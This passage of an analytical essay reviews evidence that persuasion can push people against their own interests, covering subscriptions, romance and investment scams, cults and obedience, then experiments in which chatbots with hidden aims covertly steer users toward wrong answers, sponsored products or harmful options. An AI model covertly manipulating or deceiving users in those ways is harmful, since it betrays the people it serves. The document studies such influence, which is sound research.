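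A more general objection is that people evolved among a few people they knew and now hear from thousands of strangers, some of whom study persuasion for a living. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Mercier for 80,000 Hours, compared this to food. The tastes that led our ancestors to a healthy diet now lead us to crisps that food scientists have designed to be irresistible. Mercier agreed, but replied that even overweight people eat only about 10% more than they need, which isn't bad with so much cheap food around. The comparison doesn't help him much, because a small daily excess can make someone seriously ill after twenty years, and small errors about whom to believe could add up in the same way.

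Vigilance should work best when people soon find out whether they were right to trust someone. If a friend offers to repair your computer, you will know by the evening whether to ask him again. Beth, who smokes, may wait thirty years to learn whether cigarettes have harmed her. If she reads in a misleading advertisement that the risk is low, she will find the claim plausible because most of the smokers she knows look healthy, and nothing that happens to her this year is likely to contradict it. Mercier describes such failures as "bugs in otherwise well-functioning cognitive mechanisms". That may be a fair description of the mind as a whole, but this one mistake could shorten Beth's life by ten years.

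Mercier also accepts that people can be persuaded. He says that persuading someone against her existing views takes "long-established, carefully maintained trust", clear expertise and sound arguments. Martin gave Ruth no sound arguments, but he spent years building her trust. Ruth fits Mercier's remark that converts often come for the company and believe later. Mercier's theory explains why no television advertisement could have done what Martin did, but it gives little reason to expect that Ruth would resist Martin.

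Mercier argues that mass persuasion fails partly because advertisers have no time to give arguments and can't answer the audience's objections. A swindler on the telephone can do both, and so can an AI system in conversation.

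## The case that people can be pushed against their interests

A swindler can get rich even if he fails with almost everyone he approaches. In *Phishing for Phools* (2015), the economists George Akerlof and Robert Shiller argue that competition pushes ordinary businesses to exploit people too, so if people have a weakness that someone could profit from, someone eventually will.

### Why competition rewards exploitation

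Akerlof and Shiller use "phishing" for much more than fraudulent emails. Their definition, quoted in Arnold Kling's Econlib review of their book, is roughly getting people to do things that benefit the phisher and not themselves. One of their examples is Cinnabon, which sells very fattening cinnamon rolls in airports and shopping centres, where the smell reaches people walking past. They argue that if Cinnabon hadn't thought of this, another company would have.

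Sellers don't have to be wicked to exploit people. As The New York Review of Books explains the argument, companies that refuse to do it lose out to those that do.

Suppose two firms sell the same subscription. Each makes $5 a month from every subscriber and spends $30 on advertising to attract one. The first firm emails its customers every month to ask whether they want to carry on. They stay for four months on average, so the firm earns $20 from each and loses $10 overall. The second firm keeps quiet, its customers stay for fourteen months, and it makes $40 on each. The first firm has to copy the second or close, however decent its owner is. (The lengths of stay are close to those of a real service described below, and the other numbers are invented.)

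Akerlof gave a larger example in an interview with the IMF (2015). Rating agencies tell investors how safe a bond is. As finance became more competitive, an agency that gave low ratings lost business, but investors kept relying on the ratings. The agencies overrated securities built from mortgages, and when investors found out, the market crashed.

*Phorced to phish*, a mathematical reply to the book, argues that honest traders can sometimes have the advantage. In the example above, if customers liked the reminders and twice as many signed up for the same advertising, the first firm would spend only $15 on each customer and make a profit of $5. This only works if customers know about the reminders before they sign up. Akerlof and Shiller's argument is therefore strongest where buyers can't check what they are getting until much later, if ever.

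Cigarettes are a good example. In 2006 an American federal judge found that the main tobacco companies had spent decades publicly denying dangers that they acknowledged in private. Beth could easily have got her low figure for the risk from these companies.

But someone who follows the smell to a Cinnabon may just want a cinnamon roll, so Akerlof and Shiller also need cases with better evidence than the sale itself that people acted against their interests.

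### Design tricks and forgotten subscriptions

In experiments published in 2021, Jamie Luguri and Lior Strahilevitz tested "dark patterns", which are interfaces that steer users into choices they don't want. After surveying about 2,000 Americans, they offered them a plan to protect against identity theft, free at first and then for a monthly fee. When people could just accept or decline, 11% accepted. A second group saw a button marked as recommended. To decline, they had to click through an extra screen and give a reason, and 26% accepted. A third group also had to sit through several pages about identity theft before they could refuse, and 42% accepted.

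If nobody moved in the other direction, the third design changed the answers of about a third of the people who would otherwise have declined. Some of them may have learned something about identity theft from the extra pages and sincerely changed their minds. That doesn't explain the second group, who learned almost nothing new but accepted more than twice as often as the first. The experiment ended too soon to show how many would have kept the plan once the bills arrived.

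In *Can Consumers Protect Themselves Against Privacy Dark Patterns?*, Kugler, Strahilevitz and colleagues describe the sceptics' reply that people who care enough will protect themselves. Many do, as 58% of the third group still refused. But people with less education were more likely to give in to the milder tricks, and it would be odd to infer that they wanted the plan more.

Subscriptions provide better evidence about what happens after someone signs up. Einav, Klopack and Mahoney (2025), in *Selling Subscriptions*, used records from an American payment card network to study ten large services. A subscription normally renews unless the customer cancels, but when a bank replaces an expired or stolen card, the subscription usually ends unless she enters the new details. The services lost about 2% of their original subscribers in an ordinary month and about 8% a month around the time of a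 card replacement.

Einav and colleagues estimate that these customers would have cancelled sooner if they had paid full attention every month, and that inattention raised the services' revenue by 87% on average. Customers of one service stayed for an average of 14.2 months, but would have stayed for only 3.9 if they had been paying attention. Customers of another stayed for 23.8 months and would have stayed for 20.4. The services gained more extra revenue from customers who had used their cards for expensive cash advances, which suggests that people who are bad with money lose more.

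The jump in cancellations shows only that people tend to do nothing, whichever result that produces. A defender of these companies could therefore say that customers are paying for convenience, and that those who lapsed may have liked the service but couldn't be bothered to type in a new card number. About 20% of customers who had stopped paying for at least two months came back during the study, so some lapses were probably accidents, but most didn't come back. Einav and colleagues also cite a survey in which nearly 90% of people underestimated their monthly spending on subscriptions, and people can't knowingly pay for convenience with money they don't know they are spending.

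The convenience reading therefore fits the second service fairly well but the first badly. Customers also foresee some of this. Einav and colleagues describe a newspaper experiment in which people were less likely to sign up if the subscription would renew automatically.

In 2025 Amazon agreed to pay $2.5 billion, including $1.5 billion in refunds, after the Federal Trade Commission accused it of enrolling people in Prime without clear consent and making it hard to cancel. Amazon admitted no wrongdoing. Its staff had named the cancellation process "Iliad", after Homer's long epic about the Trojan War. Completing that process is much stronger evidence that a customer didn't want Prime than accepting a refund, which is weak evidence because satisfied customers would take the money too.

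These companies mostly exploit customers' inattention without changing their values. The harm to each customer is usually small and stops when she notices the charge.

### How a long fraud works

Fraud does far more damage to each victim. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) records about a million complaints of internet crime in 2025 and $20.9 billion in losses, 26% more than the year before. Fake investments accounted for $8.6 billion of those losses, or about $118,500 per complaint, and romance scams for $929 million, or about $40,000 per complaint. The FTC, the consumer protection agency that sued Amazon, received reports of $15.9 billion in fraud losses in the same year, though some victims probably appear in both counts.

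Law enforcement agencies believe that only 2% to 6.7% of fraud victims report their losses, according to *Five Fraud Stats From 2025* (2026). The FTC estimated that the true cost of fraud in 2024 could have been as high as $195.9 billion (The Spokesman-Review, *Americans lost a record $15.9 billion to scams in 2025, FTC says*).

Even so, only a small minority fall for an investment scam in any one year. The FBI received 72,984 complaints about fake investments, or roughly one for every 4,700 Americans. Even if only 2% of victims complained, about 1% of Americans would have lost money this way that year.

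*Love as Bait* (Schokkenbroek and Snaphaan, 2025) reviews 50 studies of romance scams and divides the process into nine steps, though few scammers use all of them. The scammer usually starts with a false profile and a friendly message. He soon moves the conversation to a private channel, where the dating site can't monitor it, and spends weeks or months building trust. He writes every day, claims to share the victim's interests, talks about marriage, and often asks her to keep the relationship secret.

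Criminal groups use persuasion to run scams on an industrial scale. Some of the workers are prisoners whom traffickers lured to guarded compounds in Southeast Asia. In *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025), one of them says he had to find out each target's job, family background, hobbies, daily schedule and experience of investing. Once a worker has gained a target's trust, he has to hand the target over to a manager who specialises in taking the money.

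A scammer may never ask the victim for money. *Victim as a Service* (2025) describes a common method in which the scammer mentions his own profits until the victim asks whether she can invest too. An observer who saw only her messages and bank transfers would conclude that investing was her idea.

The victim sends a small sum to a fake trading site and sees her balance grow. Often she can withdraw some of it, which is a test a careful person would try. So she invests her savings, and perhaps takes out a loan. When she tries to withdraw the larger sum, the site demands taxes and fees, and in the end she loses all the money. If she has doubts, the scammer becomes affectionate again, makes her feel guilty, or stops replying until she is anxious.

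Scammers often take weeks or months to persuade their victims. *An Explorative Study of Pig Butchering Scams* (2024) examined victims' public accounts of these scams, which are named after the criminals' term for fattening up a victim. Cryptocurrency investment scams typically took three to eight weeks, and those that combined romance with investment took two to four months.

The victims aren't especially ignorant. *Romance Scams* describes them as typically middle-aged, well-educated women with an impulsive streak, and *We will make you like our research* reports that impulsiveness and weak self-control make people more likely to go along with scams in general. In complaints to the FBI, Americans aged 60 and over reported losing an average of about $38,000, compared with about $5,000 for people in their twenties. Older people usually have more savings to lose, so the gap doesn't show that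 they are easier to fool.

### Did the victims want the gamble or the company?

Someone who assumes people always choose what they most want could say that these victims enjoyed the risk or the romance, and that the money was the price. The best way to test this is to tell them the truth while they are still paying.

In 2025 the FBI contacted 3,780 people whom it had identified as victims of cryptocurrency investment fraud, and 78% of them didn't know they were being swindled. One was about to cash in $750,000 from his pension, and another was planning to sell her house. An FBI statement reprinted by Texas Border Business describes three earlier victims, one of whom was about to invest another $1 million, and says that none of them invested any more after agents intervened. The FBI presumably chose its best stories, and some other victims may have ignored the warnings and kept paying. But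 these three stopped because they had believed the investment was real, whereas people who like long odds don't usually stop playing roulette when someone explains how the wheel works.

The gambling explanation fits some people. In 2009 Stephen Lea, Peter Fischer and Kath Evans reported to the British government that some people who answer letters about lottery prizes or foreign fortunes suspect fraud but send a little money anyway, in case the offer is genuine. Someone who risks £20 on a chance he knows is tiny has bought something like a lottery ticket. If the chance is zero, he is worse off than he thinks, but his mistake is much smaller than that of a woman who sends her pension to a trading site she believes she has tested.

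The explanation that victims pay for company is stronger. *Romance Scams* reports that most victims in one study found losing the relationship more upsetting than losing the money. Many described the scammer as an ideal partner and found it hard to separate him from the person he had pretended to be. So the company was worth a great deal to them. But they thought they were helping a man who loved them, and would hardly have grieved like this if they had knowingly hired a stranger to read from a script.

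Some romance scammers confess, then say they have since fallen in love for real. If the victim starts paying again, she knows more than before, so her choice is better evidence that she values the company. It still isn't very good evidence, because she may believe the claim of love, which is also a lie.

Fraud victims tend to hide what happened, unlike the drinkers who Caplan thinks profess regret to avoid blame. *The Mental Health Impacts of Internet Scams* attributes the low reporting of romance scams partly to embarrassment, and the FBI referred 38 of the people it contacted in 2025 to a suicide prevention specialist. These people seem to have nothing to gain by pretending to wish they had kept their money.

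### Obeying authority

Some swindlers pose as officials instead of romantic partners. The FBI received 32,424 complaints about people impersonating the government in 2025, almost twice as many as in 2024. In about 725 complaints, the criminals sent a courier to collect gold or cash, and the losses averaged about $430,000. The victim often thinks she is protecting her savings on the instructions of the police or her bank.

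Stanley Milgram's experiments are the most famous evidence that people obey authority against their own wishes. In one version, 26 of 40 men continued to the highest switch, marked 450 volts, even though the man they thought they were shocking had screamed and then gone silent. Many sweated, trembled and begged the experimenter to let them stop.

Later work complicates Milgram's result. In 2014 Nick Haslam, Steve Loughnan and Gina Perry pooled 21 versions of the experiment and found that about 44% of volunteers obeyed to the end. Mercier points out that volunteers who believed the shocks were real obeyed less often. But when Jerry Burger repeated the experiment in 2009, stopping at 150 volts for ethical reasons, 70% of people were ready to go further, not much below Milgram's 82.5%.

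The volunteers' later opinions don't settle whether Milgram overrode their interests. When he wrote to them afterwards, 84% of those who replied said they were glad to have taken part, and about 1% were sorry. But he had already told them that nobody was hurt and that they had helped science, and they could be glad they took part while still being ashamed of what they did.

Milgram's result also doesn't fit the idea of considered interests well, because the person who seemed to be suffering was not the participant. The experiments show that an authority can get many people to do something they find very distressing for up to an hour, but not that it could get the same people to hand over their savings. The gold courier cases show that an authority can sometimes get people to do that.

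### Cults and abusive partners

In real life, people do sometimes gradually change what someone else wants, as Martin did with Ruth, but less often than stories about brainwashing suggest. In the late 1970s and early 1980s, the sociologist Eileen Barker studied the Unification Church, whose members outsiders called Moonies. Critics accused the church of irresistible mind control. Barker followed about 1,000 people who attended its residential workshops in Britain. About 90% didn't join, and most of those who did left within two years.

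People can resist a technique that fails nine times out of ten, even with those curious enough to attend a workshop. But the few who stay for decades may give up careers, savings and families, and the average failure rate is a poor measure of the harm to them.

Not everyone who leaves disowns the experience. Stuart Wright interviewed 45 people who had left such groups voluntarily, and reported in 1984 that about two thirds felt wiser for it, while only 9% felt duped or brainwashed. Trudy Solomon had found that former Moonies were more likely to talk of brainwashing if they had had contact with anti-cult campaigners. Former members' accounts of the group therefore depend partly on whom they talk to after leaving, just as what Ruth says depends on her talking only to Martin.

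The clearest cases involve lies told at the start. Keith Raniere led NXIVM, an American self-improvement company. Women joined a secret group within it after hearing, falsely, that women ran it to make its members stronger. They had to hand over naked photographs or damaging confessions to guarantee their secrecy, and some let other members brand them with a symbol without knowing that it contained Raniere's initials. Several later testified against him. In 2020 a judge sentenced him to 120 years in prison, but a few members went on defending him.

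The sociologist Evan Stark uses the term "coercive control" for a pattern of abuse in which one partner isolates the other, watches where she goes, controls her money and punishes her for disobeying. It has been a crime in England and Wales since 2015. A woman may stay with such a man because she has no money, fears losing her children, or rightly thinks he will be most dangerous when she leaves. Her staying then reflects these constraints and is weak evidence of what she wants. Other women stay because their partners have convinced them, falsely, that the abuse is their own fault, or because they have come to want only what their partners want.

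In a 1994 study, Jacquelyn Campbell and colleagues followed a group of battered women for two and a half years. By the end, most were no longer being abused, because they had left or the violence had stopped. If they had preferred living with abuse all along, it would be hard to explain why so many worked to end it.

Romance scammers use some of the same methods, and they can do so without ever meeting the victim. Schokkenbroek and Snaphaan describe scammers who demand that the victim always be available, or make her account for time away from her phone.

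### What makes an override likely

Most of these cases involve someone who has cut the victim off from other people. Milgram varied the conditions in his obedience experiments. When two other supposed volunteers refused to go on, only 4 of 40 men obeyed to the end. When the experimenter left the room and gave his orders by telephone, about a fifth did. One dissenting friend might likewise stop a woman from sending her savings to a stranger, which would explain why scammers ask for secrecy.

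Urgency makes people easier to push against their interests because it leaves them less time to develop doubts. *The Mental Health Impacts of Internet Scams* cites a review which found that people who respond to time-limited messages are more susceptible to fraud. A romance scammer may wait patiently for months, then invent a car accident and ask for money that same night.

Suppose a scammer has convinced a woman to transfer $50,000. With invented numbers, a friend would have a 50% chance of talking her out of it, her bank a 30% chance, and a night's sleep a 40% chance. If these are independent, the chance that she sends the money is 0.5 × 0.7 × 0.6, or 21%. If the scammer has also persuaded her to tell nobody and to pay within the hour, only the bank can still stop her, and the chance rises to 70%.

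Trust and repeated contact usually occur together. They let a scammer learn what a person wants and make each request look like a small step from the last. Forgotten subscriptions are an exception, since the seller does best when the customer doesn't think about him.

The last condition is slow or false feedback. Beth's case shows how slow feedback can be. Even a customer who loses $10 a month may not notice for a year. The fake trading site is worse because it pays small sums to people who test it, and they learn to trust it.

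The evidence for these conditions comes mostly from people who were harmed, which makes it hard to say how much each condition matters. A happy marriage also involves trust and repeated contact, and a woman who becomes a nun also sees less of her old friends. The conditions are a reason to look more closely at a relationship, but they don't show by themselves that anyone is acting against their own interests.

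These findings suggest some remedies. Einav and colleagues estimate that making customers confirm their subscriptions every six months would remove about 45% of the extra revenue that companies get from inattention. Holding a large bank transfer for a day would give the customer time to sleep and to talk to someone she trusts. The delay could protect someone who believes in a fake investment, but it would do much less for Ruth, who would spend the day with Martin.

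## What experiments with AI persuaders show

When a woman sends her savings to a scammer, she may be unusually lonely, he may be unusually skilful, or his method may work on almost anybody. We can't tell which from her case alone. A randomised experiment could help, but no researcher can randomly assign women to spend three years with a scammer. Human persuaders are also hard to control, because they get tired, improvise, and may lie badly when told to.

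Chatbots remove some of these difficulties. A researcher can have the same model talk to thousands of people and change only its aim, its method or the setting. If people who talk to a chatbot with a hidden aim choose differently from people who talk to the same chatbot without one, the aim probably made the difference. (The conversations still vary, since the model responds to what each person types.)

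Most of this research measures how persuasive AI is. Showing that persuasion overrode people's considered interests also requires evidence that they acted against an interest they held independently of the persuader, so what an experiment measured matters as much as the size of the effect.

### Opinions

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI with skilled human persuaders in four experiments with 18,978 conversations. In three of the experiments, participants rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged typed messages with a persuader for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. Nobody told them whether the persuader was a person or a machine. A comparison group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

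In the first two experiments, the AI persuaders moved ratings by about 14 points more than the unrelated chat did. World championship debaters moved ratings 6 points less than the AI, although they had chosen their issues, prepared in advance and could win £1,000. Debaters who then practised against the AI, using a tool that showed what it would have said at key moments, still trailed it by 4 points. Professional canvassers, who had typically held about 10,000 conversations, also trailed it by about 6 points.

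Hackenburg and colleagues think AI won because it supplied more information. It wrote about 294 words per message and replied in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took a minute and a half. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it made about 12 factual claims per conversation instead of 37, and did no better than the coached debaters. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the differences in persuasiveness.

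The experiment with the slowed-down AI is good evidence that speed or volume matters. It is weaker evidence that the number of claims matters, because the researchers changed the length, the delay and the number of claims together. It is also unclear why more claims would persuade people. Each claim might add a little to the case, or a longer list might be more likely to include an argument the person cares about. People might also take a long list as a sign of a strong case without weighing what is on it, which would be much further from rational persuasion.

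Participants were poor at spotting falsehoods. Whether they felt that a persuader had made things up was almost unrelated to the share of its claims that were false. This is some evidence against Mercier's view that people check what they hear, although he expects them to be less careful when a mistake would do them little harm.

The effects had mostly faded when Hackenburg and colleagues asked people again five to ten months later. AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero.

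Some of these people may have ended up better informed and others misled, but none of them lost anything they wanted for their own lives by forming a new opinion about a policy.

### Donations and petitions

In their fourth experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues gave people a £1 bonus and let them donate any part of it to Save the Children. Before deciding, some chatted with Anthropic's AI model Claude Opus 4.6, which had instructions to give concrete facts about what a donation achieves. Others chatted with canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the same charity for seven years. Compared with an unrelated chat, the AI raised donations by about 21 pence, more than three times the canvassers' effect of about 7 pence.

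Someone who gives 21 pence more after hearing what it buys may be doing just what she would want on reflection, so the cost to her doesn't by itself mean that persuasion overrode her considered interests. About four and a half months later, the researchers gave people another £1 and found that the earlier conversation with the AI had no detectable effect on their giving in either direction. If many of them had felt cheated, they might have given noticeably less.

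For *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues asked British adults to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. Talking to an AI persuader raised the share who signed by 13 percentage points in one experiment and 20 in another.

Information doesn't seem to explain these results. When the researchers told the AI to focus on facts about the issue, it was among the best of eight versions at changing opinions but the worst at getting signatures. The most successful version could combine all the tactics, including emotional appeals and helping people plan what they would do. Overall, the versions that changed opinions most weren't the ones that collected the most signatures.

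Opinions also changed mainly among people who hadn't supported the cause, while signatures increased mainly among those who already did. If this pattern holds up, much of the AI's effect on behaviour was more like reminding people to act on views they already held than overriding those views.

AI has much less effect on donations when nobody tells it to persuade. In Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026), *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, participants entered a lottery for £97 and decided how much of the prize they would give to a malaria charity if they won. The average donation was £25.80 among those who first discussed the decision with ChatGPT, £28.30 among those who discussed it with another participant, and £30.40 among those who didn't discuss it. These differences could have been due to chance. Each average is uncertain by about £4 either way, so the experiment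 could have missed a difference of several pounds.

People still rated the AI's advice as much more convincing than the human advice. But 87% of the AI advisers endorsed what the person was already inclined to do, compared with 47% of the human advisers. The amounts suggested by AI and human advisers both averaged about £36. Yet when the researchers asked the same model to make the decision itself, it gave the whole £97 to charity all 20 times.

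The comparison with the Save the Children experiment is loose because the charity and the stakes differed, but it suggests that the aim people give an AI matters more than how sensible its advice sounds. An adviser that mostly agrees with people is unlikely to push them to act against their interests, but it may leave their mistakes uncorrected. Beth, for example, would need such a chatbot to disagree with her if she told it she planned to keep smoking because the risk was only 5%.

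### Eight weeks of covert argument

Joshua Kalla, who worked on the campaign experiments described earlier, has also tested AI persuasion under conditions closer to ordinary use. For *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built a chatbot much like the commercial ones and recruited 3,160 American voters to use it. After four weeks, they randomly divided the users into three groups.

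The first group kept the ordinary chatbot for another eight weeks. The second group's chatbot had secret instructions to argue against each user's opinion of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever it could without arousing suspicion. The third group used the ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end.

Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, or about 0.05 points on a five-point scale. A single open conversation moved them by 0.36 standard deviations, or about half a point. On whether to pay everyone $1,500 a month, the open conversation shifted 21 people in 100. The covert arguments shifted about 1 in 100, which could have been chance.

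The covert figure, 0.034, is small partly because it is an average that includes many people whom the chatbot never tried to persuade. After five weeks, the chatbot had mentioned basic income to only a third of the group it was supposed to influence. Velez and colleagues then added an economic news story and some suggested topics to every version of the chatbot. The share rose to 60%, but basic income still came up in only about 3.4% of that group's conversations.

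We can roughly correct for this. The secret instructions raised the share of people who heard the intended argument at least once by 51 percentage points. If the instructions affected only those people, the effect on them was about 0.034 ÷ 0.51, or 0.07 standard deviations. That is twice the uncorrected effect, but still only a fifth of the effect of the open conversation.

The covert arguments were also brief. Sentences that named basic income totaled about 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the open one. Timing probably mattered too, because the researchers measured the effect of the open conversation immediately, while some people had last heard the covert argument weeks before. Among people who had given the chatbot a chance to make the argument in the last day, the estimated effect of hearing it was 0.14. Velez and colleagues warn against reading this as cause and effect,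 since those people weren't a random group.

Hearing the argument more often didn't clearly make it more persuasive. People whose earlier conversations had offered the most openings for it heard it more than twice as often as those whose conversations had offered the fewest, but it persuaded them no more. Weekly surveys also showed no sign that the effect built up over time.

The experiment is good evidence that a chatbot can't persuade people much by slipping an occasional political remark into conversations about other things. It doesn't show how the chatbot would have affected people who wanted to discuss politics every day.

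Susser and his co-authors would call this hidden influence manipulation, but a changed opinion about basic income isn't an override.

### Choices closer to people's own interests

The clearest evidence of an override comes from a quiz. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) paid participants for correct answers to questions with two options. On each question, a persuader tried to steer participants towards either the right answer or the wrong one, and participants didn't know which. Some had a human persuader, who earned money for succeeding, and others had Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024.

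People chose the wrong answer 46% of the time with a misleading AI and 35% of the time with a misleading human. The misleading AI made people less accurate than those who took the quiz alone, so although some would have got those questions wrong anyway, it cost others money.

These people wanted the right answer before the persuader said anything, and would have chosen it if they had known it. They were in the same position as Beth. The loss was small, though, and most people still resisted. The AI's influence also weakened as the quiz went on, which Liu and colleagues attributed to people discovering it was unreliable.

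#### Sponsored books

Shopping is harder to judge, because a shopper may have no settled preference among the products. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) let 2,012 regular readers choose an e-book from a real catalogue. They randomly chose a fifth of the books to be "sponsored" and promoted them in different ways. Afterwards, they asked the readers whether they had noticed any bias and which books the shop had favoured.

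| How the shop promoted the books | Chose a sponsored book | Average score for spotting them |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine that ranked them near the top | 22% | 3% |
| Chatbot that listed them first | 27% | 4% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61% | 18% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 56% | 35% |
| Chatbot told to persuade and hide it | 41% | 10% |

This is a very large effect on which book people chose. To find out whether people valued the book they had chosen, the researchers let them swap it for $1. Between 30% and 39% kept the book, with no reliable difference between the groups. The researchers then revealed which books they had promoted and let people decide again whether to swap. In the groups with a persuasive chatbot, the share who kept their book fell by about 5 percentage points, so most of those who had wanted the book still wanted it.

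If the chatbot had talked people into books they didn't want, more of them should have taken the dollar. The result looks more like constructed preference, where many readers would have been about equally happy with several books and took the one the chatbot praised. They may also have grown attached to a book once it was theirs, as the students did with their coffee mugs. But the researchers chose the sponsored books at random, so the chatbot did not systematically favour bad or expensive ones. A real shop might promote whatever earns it the most, and the same technique could then cost customers a lot.

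The labels hardly reduced the chatbot's influence, but a warning shown when manipulation is detected may work better. In *AI Watchdog*, Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues (2026) had 150 people plan a trip and research a work presentation with a chatbot that flattered them, favoured certain brands and added things they hadn't asked for. People who got no warnings followed 72% of its slanted recommendations. Showing a short alert whenever a second program detected manipulation cut this to 54%, although participants themselves flagged hardly any of the manipulative messages.

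All the groups in that experiment used the manipulative chatbot, so we don't know how many of the recommendations people would have followed without the manipulation, or whether the alerts also made them less likely to follow good advice.

#### Assistants with hidden aims

In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave 233 people imaginary problems, such as choosing a fitness tracker or dealing with criticism at work. Each problem had one good option and three harmful ones. Participants rated the options before and after discussing them with an AI assistant. Some assistants had secret instructions to steer people towards a particular harmful option.

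People shifted to a harmful option in 42% of the decisions about emotional problems after talking with one of these assistants, compared with 13% after talking with a neutral one. For purchases, the abstract gives 62% and 36%, while the results section gives 61% and 28%, but the difference is large either way. Giving the assistants a list of established psychological tactics did not make them more successful at shifting decisions. Most people found the assistants helpful.

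Sabour and colleagues had a reasonable standard of harm for the purchases, one that didn't depend on anything the assistant said. Each problem came with a customer's needs and budget, and the harmful options included a tracker that cost too much and one that might not exist. But the customer was imaginary, and people may be less careful with someone else's imaginary money than with their own. For the emotional problems, the researchers decided that venting or blaming oneself was worse than making a plan. They are probably right in general, but a participant might reasonably disagree about a particular case.

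In the largest of these experiments, Google DeepMind tested its Gemini 3 Pro model on 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026, *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*). The model promoted one side of a public policy, one of two investment funds or one of two food supplements. In one version, the researchers told it to use manipulative tactics such as appeals to fear and guilt. In the other, they gave it the same hidden aim but told it not to deceive anyone.

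The comparison group read cards that also favoured one side, so the results show only what a conversation adds to one-sided reading. They do not show how much one-sided influence changes people overall.

The conversations added most to persuasion on the funds, where both versions made people more likely to switch sides and to stake a small bonus on their choice. On policy, they changed opinions and made people more willing to sign a petition, but had no clear effect on donations. On supplements, the version with manipulative tactics persuaded more people to switch sides, but neither version had a clear effect on what people did. The version without manipulative tactics strengthened existing preferences less than the cards did. The cards may have been more persuasive on this subject because they looked like reviews by people who had tried the supplements.

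Manipulative tactics didn't reliably make the model more successful. In the policy conversations, they appeared in 30% of replies from the version instructed to use them and 9% of replies from the other, but the two versions did about equally well. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less success, and disparaging other people with more. These are only correlations, and the model may have used guilt mainly on people who were already resisting. Still, counting a chatbot's manipulative remarks isn't enough to tell whether it is harming its users.

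Akbulut and colleagues call their subject harmful manipulation, but they didn't measure whether anyone was worse off. The petition always matched the person's final opinion, so nobody signed against their current view. One fund was risky and the other steady, but either could suit a sensible investor. The funds and supplements were invented. The experiment shows that a model with a hidden aim can change people's choices, including some with a little real money at stake. It doesn't show that those choices went against what people independently wanted.

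### The gap between the laboratory and the world

The difference between 0.36 and 0.034 supports two opposite conclusions. One is that laboratory experiments make AI look far more powerful than it is. Researchers pay people to have a long conversation on a subject they would rarely raise themselves. In one week of September 2026, about 0.5% of American conversations with Anthropic's chatbot concerned elections or voting, according to company figures cited by Velez and colleagues. If a conversation changes the minds of 21% of people, but only 2% of voters ever have one, the chatbot changes the minds of about 0.4% of voters, and part of that effect soon fades.

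A company that tried harder to persuade its customers would also risk losing them. Even with such restrained instructions, users rated Velez and colleagues' covert chatbot as slightly more biased and were less inclined to keep using it.

The field test also understates what a determined persuader could do. Velez and colleagues gave their chatbot one subject and told it to be discreet. They didn't train it to persuade, and its users had used it for only a month and knew they were in a study. Before the main experiment, they had also paid users to discuss social media with the chatbot, and had secretly told some versions to be positive about it. Opinions moved by 0.17 standard deviations, and a shift of 0.10 remained three weeks later. So the same chatbot could persuade people once they were discussing the relevant subject.

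These conclusions conflict less than they seem to, because they apply to different situations. For politics, the field test is better evidence than the laboratory experiments, and it suggests that a general-purpose chatbot would struggle to change many votes covertly. But a customer who asks a chatbot which book to buy has already raised the subject, so the chatbot doesn't have to wait for a chance to persuade her. In Salvi and colleagues' experiment, the persuasive chatbot sold sponsored books to 34 more people in every 100 than the one that only listed them first. The effect might be smaller in a real shop, but not because the subject seldom came up.

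Scammers choose the subject and keep writing for months. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* describes a small test of how well AI could do the same job. For a week, 22 people exchanged messages with one person and one AI, believing both were human. They trusted the AI more and complied with its requests 46% of the time, compared with 18% for the human. The sample is too small for the exact figures to be reliable. The result suggests that AI can build trust, but it doesn't show that people would have gone on to send their savings.

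### What researchers can't ethically test

Akbulut and colleagues say it would be indefensible to cause real harm in an experiment, so researchers can't produce the most serious overrides of people's considered interests. They can put a £1 bonus at risk, but not a pension. They can't cut someone off from her friends, or invent a car accident and ask her for money that night. No ethics committee should let them use a chatbot to stop the smoker from ever quitting.

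Researchers also have to protect the people a swindler would target. Sabour and colleagues rightly excluded anyone with a reported mental or physical health condition, so their results can't show how a hidden aim affects someone who is ill or desperate. Because researchers usually tell participants the truth at the end, they can't observe whether a false belief or a new set of values would last for years. Outsiders can't check everything either, since Hackenburg and colleagues kept most of their conversations private, partly because someone could use them to train more persuasive models.

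Researchers could run a better test within these constraints. They could ask people to set a spending limit for a month, then have some of them shop with an assistant that tries to get them to exceed it by a few dollars. A week later, when people no longer had the assistant, the researchers could ask whether they wished they had kept to the limit. People would have set the standard themselves before using the assistant, and the researchers could refund the money. If many people broke the limit and regretted it, that would be good evidence that persuasion can override considered interests in small ways. It wouldn't show whether the same assistant could persuade a lonely customer to sell her house over the course of a year.
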